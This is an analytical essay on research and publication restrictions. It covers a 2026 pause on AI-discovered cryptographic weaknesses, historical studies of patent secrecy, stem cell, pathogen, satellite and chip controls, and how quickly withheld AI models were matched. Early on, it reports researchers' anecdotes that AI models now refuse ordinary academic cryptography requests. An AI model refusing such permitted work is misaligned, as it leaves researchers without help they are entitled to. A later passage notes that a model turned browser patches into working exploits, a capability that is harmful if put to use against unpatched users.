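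Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, is more worried about public research. His colleagues report that AI models now refuse ordinary academic requests that they would have accepted weeks earlier. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while small firms and independent researchers go without. He predicts that some American cryptographers would move to Europe, others would join AI companies and work in secret, and talented foreign students would study elsewhere. The reports of refusals are anecdotal and the rest is prediction, but this kind of displacement is plausible. Researchers who left the open field would not necessarily become less careful, but fewer outsiders could check their work.

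Grubbs also argues that engineers need AI to understand the new weaknesses, find vulnerable systems and design replacements. NIST's existing post-quantum standards partly meet this need, because most organisations have to install new methods rather than invent them, and Anthropic's policy allows that. However, the policy forbids research into new attacks on the post-quantum standards, which are newer and less tested than the methods they replace. If they contain a serious flaw, it would be best to find it before the whole internet depends on them.

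Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that if researchers can't look for vulnerabilities, American consumers, businesses and government agencies may stay exposed to flaws that someone else finds. His examples of the Clipper chip and the Snowden leaks show that the NSA's interests can conflict with those of people who rely on encryption. The proposed first look raises the same concern, because the agency could use a weakness against foreign targets before the public learned of it. But Castro's examples concern attempts to weaken protection, and they don't show that publishing a method of attack would be safe while millions of systems still depend on the old mathematics.

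Secrecy has already caused some confusion. Soghoian complains that the government has not named any affected algorithm, that experts who know the details have apparently promised to keep quiet, and that the public has to rely on hints. He fears that replacing encryption in a hurry, without the years of testing that preceded the year 2000 software changes, could itself bring down important systems. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the warnings and calls the matter a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

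### What two separate discoveries imply about the time bought

Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with similar models could do the same. As an illustration, suppose that three companies had models strong enough for the search and that their chances of success were independent. The probability that at least two would succeed in the same year would be 0.03% if each had a 1% chance of finding a weakness that year, and 50% if each had a 50% chance. Two successes therefore make it unlikely that the search was very difficult for the leading companies.

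But the two companies' chances were probably not independent. Both had models that had recently become much better at mathematics, and each may have known that the other was likely to try. A company with weaker models might have almost no chance until its models reach a similar level, and a good chance soon afterwards. In that case the delay depends mostly on how far behind the followers are, and much less on the number of followers, which the earlier time-bought formula emphasises.

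Estimates of that gap vary. Reuters' source mentioned 90 days. Nic Carter, a critic of the pause whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Chinese models that anyone can download to make the discoveries after six to nine months, while Mowshowitz guesses closer to twelve. OpenAI and Anthropic had just under seven months from their joint statement to finish moving their own systems by the end of June 2027, which a twelve-month delay would cover but 90 days would not. All of these delays would end well before the federal deadlines of 2030 and later, although NIST has said it will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older methods.

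The estimate would be firmer if the companies had said how far apart their discoveries were, but their joint statement omits this, and they are keeping the exact timelines secret. A gap of two weeks would suggest that a finding follows almost automatically once a model is good enough, while a gap of five months would leave more room for luck or skill.

They also did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, a third group would probably find them too, and the secret would not last long. If they had found different ones, any particular weakness might stay hidden for longer, but more would probably remain to be found. Because an attacker needs only one that works, withholding a single result would then protect less than it seems to, even if nobody rediscovered it.

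The warnings have also made the weaknesses easier to find. Rivals now know that AI can find weaknesses in deployed cryptography, and outside experts have spent days publicly working out where to look. The companies and the government had a good reason to announce the discoveries, since organisations will not replace their encryption early without being told why. The announcement may have shortened the delay before rivals find the weaknesses, while giving defenders a reason to use that time.

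It is too early to say whether the pause helped. The events are only weeks old, the affected systems are still secret, and no government has shown that it has found the same weaknesses. Later evidence could include the dates of the two discoveries, a similar finding by a company outside the United States, and a record of how quickly organisations changed their encryption. A lack of known attacks would prove little, because an intelligence service that could read its rivals' messages would try to hide it.

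## Studies that measure what restrictions did to research and industry

The 2026 cryptography pause is too recent to have produced much data, but researchers have used patents, papers and sales figures to estimate the effects of several older American restrictions. The better studies compare restricted work with similar unrestricted work to estimate what would have happened without the restriction. These studies come closer than anything else to measuring displacement, but they provide much less evidence about misuse, which leaves few traces in patents or papers.

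### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress gave the US Patent Office power to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm national defence. An inventor who received a secrecy order got no patent while it lasted, had no right of appeal, and from 1941 risked up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications. The orders covered 45% of the cryptography applications that eventually became patents, and 38% of those in radar. In November 1945 the office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once, keeping fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy.

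Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to estimate how secrecy had affected later invention. Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, and later patents cited these more than 1.5 times as often as typical ones, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would mislead. Gross instead used differences in how long the secrecy lasted. An order on a 1940 application delayed the patent by about two and a half years on average, while an order on a 1945 application caused hardly any delay. He measured the gap in citations between secret patents and others of the same technical class and year, then checked whether this gap changed between early and late applications. He left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed secret after the war.

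For companies outside the government's wartime research programme, long secrecy reduced follow-on invention. Secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to receive at least one citation by 1979. Gross found no such pattern among patents that officials had reviewed but left open, so secrecy was probably the cause. Most of the difference came from inventions filed three or four years after the secret one. Later inventors cited both groups about equally, which suggests that secrecy reduced follow-on work for a few years but not permanently.

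Gross found no detectable loss for companies that worked for the wartime research office. These contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers, which may explain the difference. If so, sharing with vetted suppliers prevented much of the harm from secrecy. But contractors also had a guaranteed customer and were unlike other companies in further ways, which could also explain the result.

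The estimates imply that a company whose wartime patent applications in a field had all been made secret was roughly 25 to 30 percentage points less likely to patent in that field after the war than one with hardly any secret applications, allowing for their pre-war records. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was larger for small companies. Patent records can't show whether these companies stopped inventing in the field or only stopped applying for patents. Gross leans towards the view that they stopped inventing, because large companies, which could have relied on trade secrets more easily, changed less.

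Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly.

To test whether the secrecy held, Gross took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles between 1940 and 1945 and traced them through the text of other patents and digitised books. Until 1945, the use of words from secret patents did not rise relative to words from open ones. It jumped starting that year, when the secrecy orders ended. This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, though ordinary military classification also protected some of the same technology. It does not show what foreign governments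 learned from spies, or whether Germany or Japan would have built anything useful with the information.

Gross studied only American patents, so the study also doesn't measure displacement to other countries. Even the total loss to American invention is uncertain. The technical classes with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly before the war and kept growing quickly afterwards. Citation records begin only in 1947, so they miss any follow-on inventions patented before then.

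Two inventors of encryption devices received secrecy orders in 1978 under a peacetime version of this law. That version is still in force, but the patent office now uses it sparingly, with 1,171 new orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015. An AI laboratory can avoid it by not applying for a patent, and one that keeps its training methods as trade secrets has little reason to apply.

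### Stem cell funding after 2001

In 1998 scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them destroys an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush decided that federal money could pay for research on cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. States, companies and charities could still fund all of this work. The policy lasted until March 2009.

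Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, followed the papers that cited 16 important early articles on these cells. As a control they used RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. It was another American breakthrough of 1998, it spread abroad at a similar rate before 2001, and the new policy did not touch it. Few laboratories could switch between the two subjects. In simplified form, the estimate is

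R = (U_s / F_s) ÷ (U_r / F_r)

where U is the growth in citing papers from the United States after the policy, F is the growth in those from other countries, and the subscripts s and r stand for stem cells and RNA interference. If the policy had no effect, R should be about 1. An R of 0.6 means that American stem cell research was 40% below the level its foreign counterpart and the control field would have predicted.

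| Period | American output compared with the predicted level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | No statistically significant difference |

The recovery began before much state money had arrived. New Jersey paid out the first state research grants in December 2005. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 but recovered almost completely, while those at other institutions recovered only partly. Rich universities could raise private money and build the separate laboratories that the rules required for work federal grants could not support. By 2006 the Harvard Stem Cell Institute had raised about $50 million from donors.

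American researchers also got round the limits by working with foreign partners. Papers that Americans wrote with colleagues abroad fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards, whereas papers by Americans alone dropped more sharply. Some of the restricted work therefore continued with American participation, in laboratories where the American rules did not apply. A count of work "lost" to other countries would not reflect that participation.

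R is an imperfect measure of damage because it falls when foreign research grows as well as when American research shrinks. If American stem cell papers doubled, foreign ones quadrupled, and RNA interference papers tripled everywhere, R would be 0.5 even though American output had risen. The percentages in the table therefore describe America's position relative to other countries, not the share of projects that stopped. Furman and colleagues also couldn't fully separate the policy's effect from that of the uncertainty that preceded it, since the decline began in the year of the announcement. Their method also misses new lines of research that did not cite the early articles.

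Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted papers directly in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* and reached a milder conclusion. American researchers had a 34% share of the 1,847 papers they identified on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010, the same as for RNA interference and slightly more than for other stem cell research. They found no significant overall loss to American science, although they too saw an early lag. The two results are compatible if the policy delayed American work for several years and a later burst of papers hid the delay in the total. Only 42 papers on these cells appeared in the first five years, so the total gives little weight to the period when the policy hurt most.

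The policy did change where the work took place. Within the United States, it became concentrated in states that funded it, and California alone produced 30% of American papers. Almost 30% of American papers had a foreign co-author. American stem cell researchers worked with partners in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive countries. In the control fields, the ratio was 1.5. Vakili and colleagues quote another researcher's interviews in China, India and Brazil, which suggest that scientists there saw American reluctance as an opportunity.

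Moon and Cho, whose results Vakili and colleagues also report, studied the creation of new cell lines, the work the policy targeted. The American share of this work fell by about 6% relative to other embryonic stem cell research, while countries with flexible rules gained. This is roughly what opponents of restriction mean by displacement, though the amount is small.

Countries with stricter rules did much worse than the United States. Germany, Japan, France and seven others, where law or custom constrained the research itself, produced 11% of embryonic stem cell papers but 25% of papers on RNA interference. The 34 countries with flexible rules produced 54% of the stem cell papers and 37% of those on RNA interference. Restricting the research itself appears to reduce a country's output far more than restricting one source of funding. Some of the gap may reflect scientists' own moral objections,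 which would have kept them out of the field even without a law.

This is probably the best-documented case of researchers working around a limit, but the government imposed the limit because it objected to the destruction of embryos. Nobody expected a laboratory in Singapore or Israel to be more hazardous than one in Wisconsin. The studies therefore offer some evidence of how much work moves, but not of how carefully researchers handle it where it moves.

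### Pathogen rules after the anthrax letters

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, used false information and a falsified letterhead to open an account with a supplier of microbes, then ordered three vials of plague bacteria. No law forbade him to have them, so the authorities could charge him only with fraud. Congress responded by making laboratories register before they shipped or received the most dangerous organisms, known as select agents. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, two more laws required everyone who possessed such organisms to register, required security checks on staff, and barred some categories of people altogether. These laws limit access to the organisms but leave scientists free to publish.

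In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) compared research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover, as a control. The annual number of anthrax and Ebola papers rose, new authors arrived and more institutions took part, although opponents had feared that scientists would abandon the field. But more authors also left after a short time, a change that Dias and colleagues did not find in *Klebsiella* research. American scientists collaborated more with foreign scientists on Ebola but less on part of the anthrax research.

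The largest change was in cost. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the number of research papers for each million dollars of funding:

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Research on the control organism, *Klebsiella*, also became more expensive. Dividing by that increase leaves a rise of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Government money for biodefence rose steeply after the attacks, and a sudden increase in funding tends to produce fewer papers per dollar, especially at first, when laboratories are building facilities and hiring. *Klebsiella* had no comparable increase in funding, so it is a weak control. Morse, who worked at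 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and helped design the original rules, adds that the studies may have shifted towards costly animal experiments. Still, about 40% of the researchers who answered a survey in 2004 and 2005 said they had spent research money on required security upgrades, so the rules did cause some of the extra cost.

The same surge hides any work that the rules discouraged, since the number of papers might have fallen without the new money. The study does show that a government can offset a restriction's deterrent effect by paying for the research it still wants, which the stem cell policy was not designed to do.

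Morse also reports data that come close to measuring misuse. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of possible thefts, losses or releases of select agents. None involved a theft. Investigators confirmed that one of 3,412 shipments was lost, and the FBI concluded that a shipping facility had destroyed the package.

That record is reassuring, but it can't show that the rules prevented any thefts. Laboratories didn't previously have to report in the same way, so there is no earlier rate to compare. Thefts were presumably rare anyway. If one had occurred every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in seven years would be about 50% (e^(−0.7)), even if the rules had no effect. Reports also depend on laboratories noticing a theft. The anthrax in the 2001 letters apparently came from a federal laboratory, which suggests an insider took it, and someone with authorised access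 may be able to take a sample without the inventory showing that anything is missing.

Would-be attackers could also bypass laboratories, because many select agents occur in nature and a person with some training in microbiology could isolate them there. The rules therefore protect more against the theft of organisms like smallpox, which no longer circulates, than against the collection of organisms like anthrax from soil. Nobody has measured how many people have tried theft or collection.

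### Satellite exports after 1999

American export controls on commercial satellites are the usual example of a restriction that handed an industry to foreign competitors. In the 1990s American manufacturers launched some satellites on Chinese rockets and, after several launches failed, helped to work out why. Members of Congress concluded that this help could improve Chinese missiles. From March 1999 a new law put communications satellites on the State Department's munitions list, so exporters needed the kind of licence required for weapons, even for sales to allies and for many technical discussions with foreign customers.

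Customers complained of delays, and the European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space offered satellites that it advertised as free of the restricted American parts. China launched several of them. Trade groups and analysts generally put the American share of satellite manufacturing at around two-thirds or more before the change and at half or less within a decade. Their figures vary widely because some count orders and others revenue, and some include government satellites, for which American companies face little foreign competition.

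It is even less clear how much of the decline the rules caused. No similar American industry escaped them, so these estimates mostly compare the industry before and after the rules. Demand collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended in about 2001, and customers ordered so few large satellites each year that a handful of contracts could shift the market. European companies had also been improving with their governments' support. Advertisements for satellites without American parts are better evidence than the market shares, because they show that at least some buyers were trying to avoid the rules.

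A January 2013 law allowed looser controls, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in 2014. By then China had a reliable family of rockets. Supporters of the rules cared most about whether they had slowed China's missile programme, and the figures on market share don't measure that. European manufacturers were not obviously careless, except that they were willing to use Chinese rockets, which Congress had wanted to prevent.

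### Scrutiny of scientists with ties to China

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health began investigating whether scientists it funded had concealed foreign positions or money. The Justice Department started its China Initiative the same year to prosecute theft of trade secrets and related offences, and closed it in 2022. Both programmes made collaboration with China riskier, though neither banned it.

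If scrutiny persuades scientists to leave the country, they take skills that aren't recorded in any paper. This matters for AI because, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied at Chinese universities as undergraduates. Even where confidentiality agreements stop researchers from handing over code, they still remember which approaches failed. A policy meant to keep knowledge in the United States could therefore send some of it abroad. It is hard to measure how much useful knowledge moves this way, or how much espionage such investigations prevent.

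### Chip controls and efficient methods

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train AI, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The rules limited an input to AI development, so Chinese developers could still read and publish methods research. The controls also gave them a reason to do more of it, because methods that need less computing power are more useful to developers who are short of chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* summarizes this argument as "Scarcity fosters innovation". In this view, China will eventually make its own advanced chips and will then have both plenty of computing power and better ways of using it.

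DeepSeek is the standard example of a Chinese laboratory adapting to hardware limits. It trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, a chip that complied with the early export rules. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also describes Chinese laboratories as adapting in this way. But efficiency saves money everywhere, and American companies were pursuing it too. We can't tell from DeepSeek's success whether it would have developed the same methods without the restrictions, or what it would have achieved with more chips.

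*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted how often developers on the software site GitHub "forked" projects related to language models, or copied them to modify. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project among projects associated with China and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States, a difference of about one additional copy of each project every eight weeks. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to computing power. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted, relative to American research, towards compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them by changing few of their parameters.

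The timing fits the idea that scarcity encouraged efficiency, but Jin and colleagues rightly describe their results as associations. American developers are an imperfect comparison group because they differed from Chinese developers in more than their access to chips. Chinese policy was already promoting open-source software, Chinese companies were releasing many new models, and access from China to leading American models was uncertain. A fork also shows only interest in a project, not that anyone found a cheaper way to train a model.

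Evidence about companies is thin too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had hindered innovation. Affected companies in the study spent more on research and filed more patents. But companies that have to replace foreign suppliers would be expected to spend more, and the spending may produce only a costlier version of something they could previously buy. In January 2026, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa wrote in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that there was still little empirical evidence on how the controls affected the finances of the companies they targeted.

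The controls may have both encouraged better methods and slowed Chinese AI overall. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, the analyst Sanders says that even with smuggling, the controls make Chinese AI development much more expensive. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* judged that China had enough chips to match the leading American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 processors. But if the trend continued, a single leading model would need millions of processors by 2030, and China's shortage could become much more serious. That forecast depends partly on how many chips China can produce. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his network of companies aimed for more than 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. CSIS takes the claim seriously, though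 he had an obvious interest in sounding confident.

The case offers mixed evidence on limiting ideas. Developers who lack chips can partly compensate with better methods, so chip controls work less well when methods circulate freely. Withholding an efficient method would prevent some of this, but the chip shortage also gives Chinese researchers a strong incentive to find the method themselves. Neither kind of limit restricts finished models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't prevent a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

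### Displacement and misuse across the cases

| Restriction | Output lost | Output moved abroad | Recovery time | Misuse measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent secrecy orders, 1940–45 | Less follow-on invention; some companies left the field | Not measured | Follow-on gap faded after about four years; companies' shift lasted until at least 1960 | No, only whether inventions stayed out of print |
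| Stem cell funding limits, 2001–09 | Up to 59% below the predicted level in 2002–03; no significant loss over the decade | Some, often through joint work | About six years | No; the objection was ethical |
| Pathogen rules after 2001 | No fall in papers, but a higher cost for each | Little sign of it | Not known for costs | Partly: thefts and losses, with no earlier baseline |
| Satellite export rules, 1999–2014 | Market share; amount disputed | Some sales went to European manufacturers | Not known | No |
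| Chip controls on China, from 2022 | Not settled | Does not apply; the target was foreign | Still in force | No |

In most of these cases, restricted researchers looked for another route, and those with money or foreign contacts usually found one. That supports part of the displacement claim, but displacement is not usually complete. American companies lost years of follow-on work to secrecy orders, and countries that restricted stem cell research itself were still behind at the end of the decade.

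None of the studies gives a value for d, the displaced share of the work. To calculate it, researchers would have to identify the projects that stopped and then show that others took up the same projects because they had stopped. National shares of papers or sales don't show this, since foreign output may have been growing anyway. The studies contain even less about k, the relative risk of the work when others do it, so they don't establish whether d × k is below 1.

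The evidence is also biased towards critics of restriction, because the costs are easier to observe than the benefits. Databases record where and when papers are published, so researchers can see work moving to another country, but they have no similar record of attacks that never happened. They can measure most of the costs within a few years, but may need an adversary's own records to see a benefit. The clearest example of a benefit is Germany's failure to recognise graphite as a moderator, which came to light only because historians could reconstruct what German physicists had tried.

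## AI methods and models that were withheld, and how soon others matched them

Studies of older restrictions rarely show when outsiders matched a restricted result. The delay is easier to measure in AI, because developers announce models on known dates and testers can run rival models on the same problems. In most of the well-documented cases, however, developers withheld trained weights or limited access to a service, and only a few cases involve a method that a developer did not share.

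### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company described the model in a paper but released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared, including fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released the next two sizes in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases it looked for signs of misuse, and four outside research organisations studied the models under legal agreements.

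By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size copy. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained his copy in about a week on a more powerful machine than OpenAI's, according to his post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He planned to publish it but changed his mind after talking with other researchers.

Leahy's copy turned out to be much worse than GPT-2. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 43.8 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 18.7 for GPT-2. On another test, the figures were 109.5 and 8.6. In an *Addendum* to his posts, Leahy explained that he had lacked some details of OpenAI's training and that small differences in settings had mattered a lot. He still withheld the weights, partly because someone could have used them as a shortcut to a stronger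 model.

The two Brown University students released their copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 in late August. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that neither had worked on language models before and puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most test sets. They had adapted openly released code from Grover, a fake news generator, which helped them reproduce a model that OpenAI had withheld.

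OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months, but another group released a substitute after six. As in the unilateralist's curse, one group's decision to release was enough to make such a model available, even though OpenAI had held back.

Solaiman and colleagues found people on public forums discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they seemed to lack the skill, and nobody appeared to be writing code for it. Governments and skilled criminals are harder to monitor. One of OpenAI's partners showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In November 2019, OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse, and other developers had already released larger models.

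I don't think OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 settles much either way, because the model was too weak to be very useful to criminals. Critics can say the delay was pointless, and defenders can reply that OpenAI could only have learned this by waiting. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that a model of its class cost about $20 to train by 2024. That year Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI during the delay, compared the problem to trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

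### Image generators in 2022

In April 2022 OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions. The company admitted users from a waiting list, blocked requests for violent or sexual images, and did not release the model's weights. Google announced a similar system in May but did not open it to the public. In August the startup Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which was roughly comparable in quality and could run on a good home graphics card.

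Stability AI did not need OpenAI's weights or code to release an open alternative about four and a half months after DALL-E 2. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into an image step by step, and in December 2021 university researchers in Germany had published a way to do this on a compressed version of the image, which needs much less computing power. OpenAI's and Google's limits on access had no effect on that line of work.

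Stability AI planned to offer a hosted service first and release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later.

In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using freely available image generators to make sexual images of children. The limits on DALL-E 2 could have delayed this misuse by a few months at most, although they may have kept OpenAI's own system from adding to it.

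### Reasoning models in 2024 and 2025

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out many intermediate steps before answering. The company said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more training and more computing time per answer. It did not publish the details of its training method. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

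DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper explaining the training. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1 130 days behind the first closed model to reach its level. DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO, which has the model answer each problem several times and compares the answers with one another:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

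Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that problem. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. If one answer in four is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the correct answer gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Comparing answers with each other removes the need for a second model that estimates how well the first should be doing. DeepSeek reported that such training, without any worked examples of reasoning, raised a base model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

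DeepSeek had published the GRPO algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so OpenAI's secrecy could not have kept GRPO from DeepSeek. The Tülu developers described their similar method in November, before R1. OpenAI's launch did give its rivals evidence that this approach deserved a large investment. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough shows others that the result is possible. Another of its examples is the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information.

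OpenAI could not have sold o1 without giving its rivals this hint. R1 then spread the method much further than o1 had. According to Epoch AI, several Chinese laboratories released open weights after seeing DeepSeek do so, and Baidu named DeepSeek as a reason for dropping its commitment to closed models. It is hard to say what misuse followed from publishing the method, because criminals use finished models, and knowing that a fraud involved a chatbot doesn't tell us whether it depended on this kind of training.

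| What the developer withheld | First close match | Delay | How it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-2 weights, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | OpenAI's paper, Grover's code and donated computing |
| DALL-E 2 weights, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | About 4.5 months | Separate, openly published research |
| o1 training recipe, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 130 days | DeepSeek's own methods, and news that the approach worked |

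### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

These three cases may be unusual, so researchers have also measured how far open-weight models generally trail closed ones. Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a combined index of tests to when the weights of a model with the same score were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

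The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro a score of 55 when the model launched in October. That put it ahead of three leading American models and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Other tests suggest a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a wider gap on those with private questions. These are probably a better guide, because developers can tune their models to public questions, deliberately or not. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short cyber tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks, and found that the lag had narrowed since 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a slightly longer estimate from October 2026.

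| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Computer attacks | 6–10 months |
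| AISI, July 2026 | Computer attacks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computer attacks | 6–7 months |

Measures of the lag can disagree even about a single model. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, 71 days behind, the time since OpenAI released GPT-4o. But SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, about seven months after GPT-4o's release.

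A trailing model can still be dangerous. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to be well behind the strongest American models at computer attacks. Yet according to Epoch AI, its successor, GLM-5.3, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses first.

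Secrecy accounts for only part of the lag, because followers would need time to train their models even if the leaders published everything. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a training run might take. With a four-month lag, that would leave about one month for working out the method, so full publication might shorten the lag by only one month. This estimate is rough, since some training runs are much shorter and followers may start before they have every detail.

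In the other direction, these figures understate the full delay between a leader's first success and an open-weight match, though it is unclear by how much. Raschka and Epoch AI count from a closed model's public release, and laboratories may have had the same ability for months before that. Anthropic, for instance, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected customers.

### Two refutations in one month

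Laboratories with similar models can match each other much faster. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture more than two decades old. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. The hypothesis held that the worst-case time for n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some constant c above zero. Both companies found algorithms that take less time than this for every such c, once n is large enough.

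OpenAI released its work on 26 October. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, so it cannot have copied OpenAI's published proof. It seems likely that both companies' models had recently become good enough to solve the problem, which also fits with the weaknesses that the two companies separately found in deployed cryptography. Rumours and the habit of testing new models on famous problems seem less likely explanations, though they might account for part of the coincidence.

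Neither company withheld this result for long, so the case doesn't measure the effect of a restriction. It does suggest that if OpenAI had kept its algorithm secret, it would have gained almost no time over Anthropic, but perhaps several months over developers with weaker models. Publication also helped others quickly. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

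### Which routes a publication limit closes

| Route | Example | Does a limit on publication close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | The Brown students' copy of GPT-2 | Mostly, if every group with the result complies |
| Staff moves | Researchers leaving Google DeepMind for its rivals | No, and strict limits may encourage people to leave |
| Independent work | The two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | No, though silence avoids giving rivals a hint |
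| Distillation | Smaller models trained on R1's answers | No; limits on access can hinder it |
| Theft and leaks | Stable Diffusion's weights | No; this takes better security |
| Cheaper computing | A GPT-2-class model for $20 in 2024 | No |

Of these, distillation most undermines the idea that a laboratory can protect its lead by not publishing, because a rival can train on a model's answers without knowing how the developer built it.

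Epoch AI estimates that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, might let a developer reach a given level of capability with several times less computing power. About 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, were enough to pass much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to other models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens.

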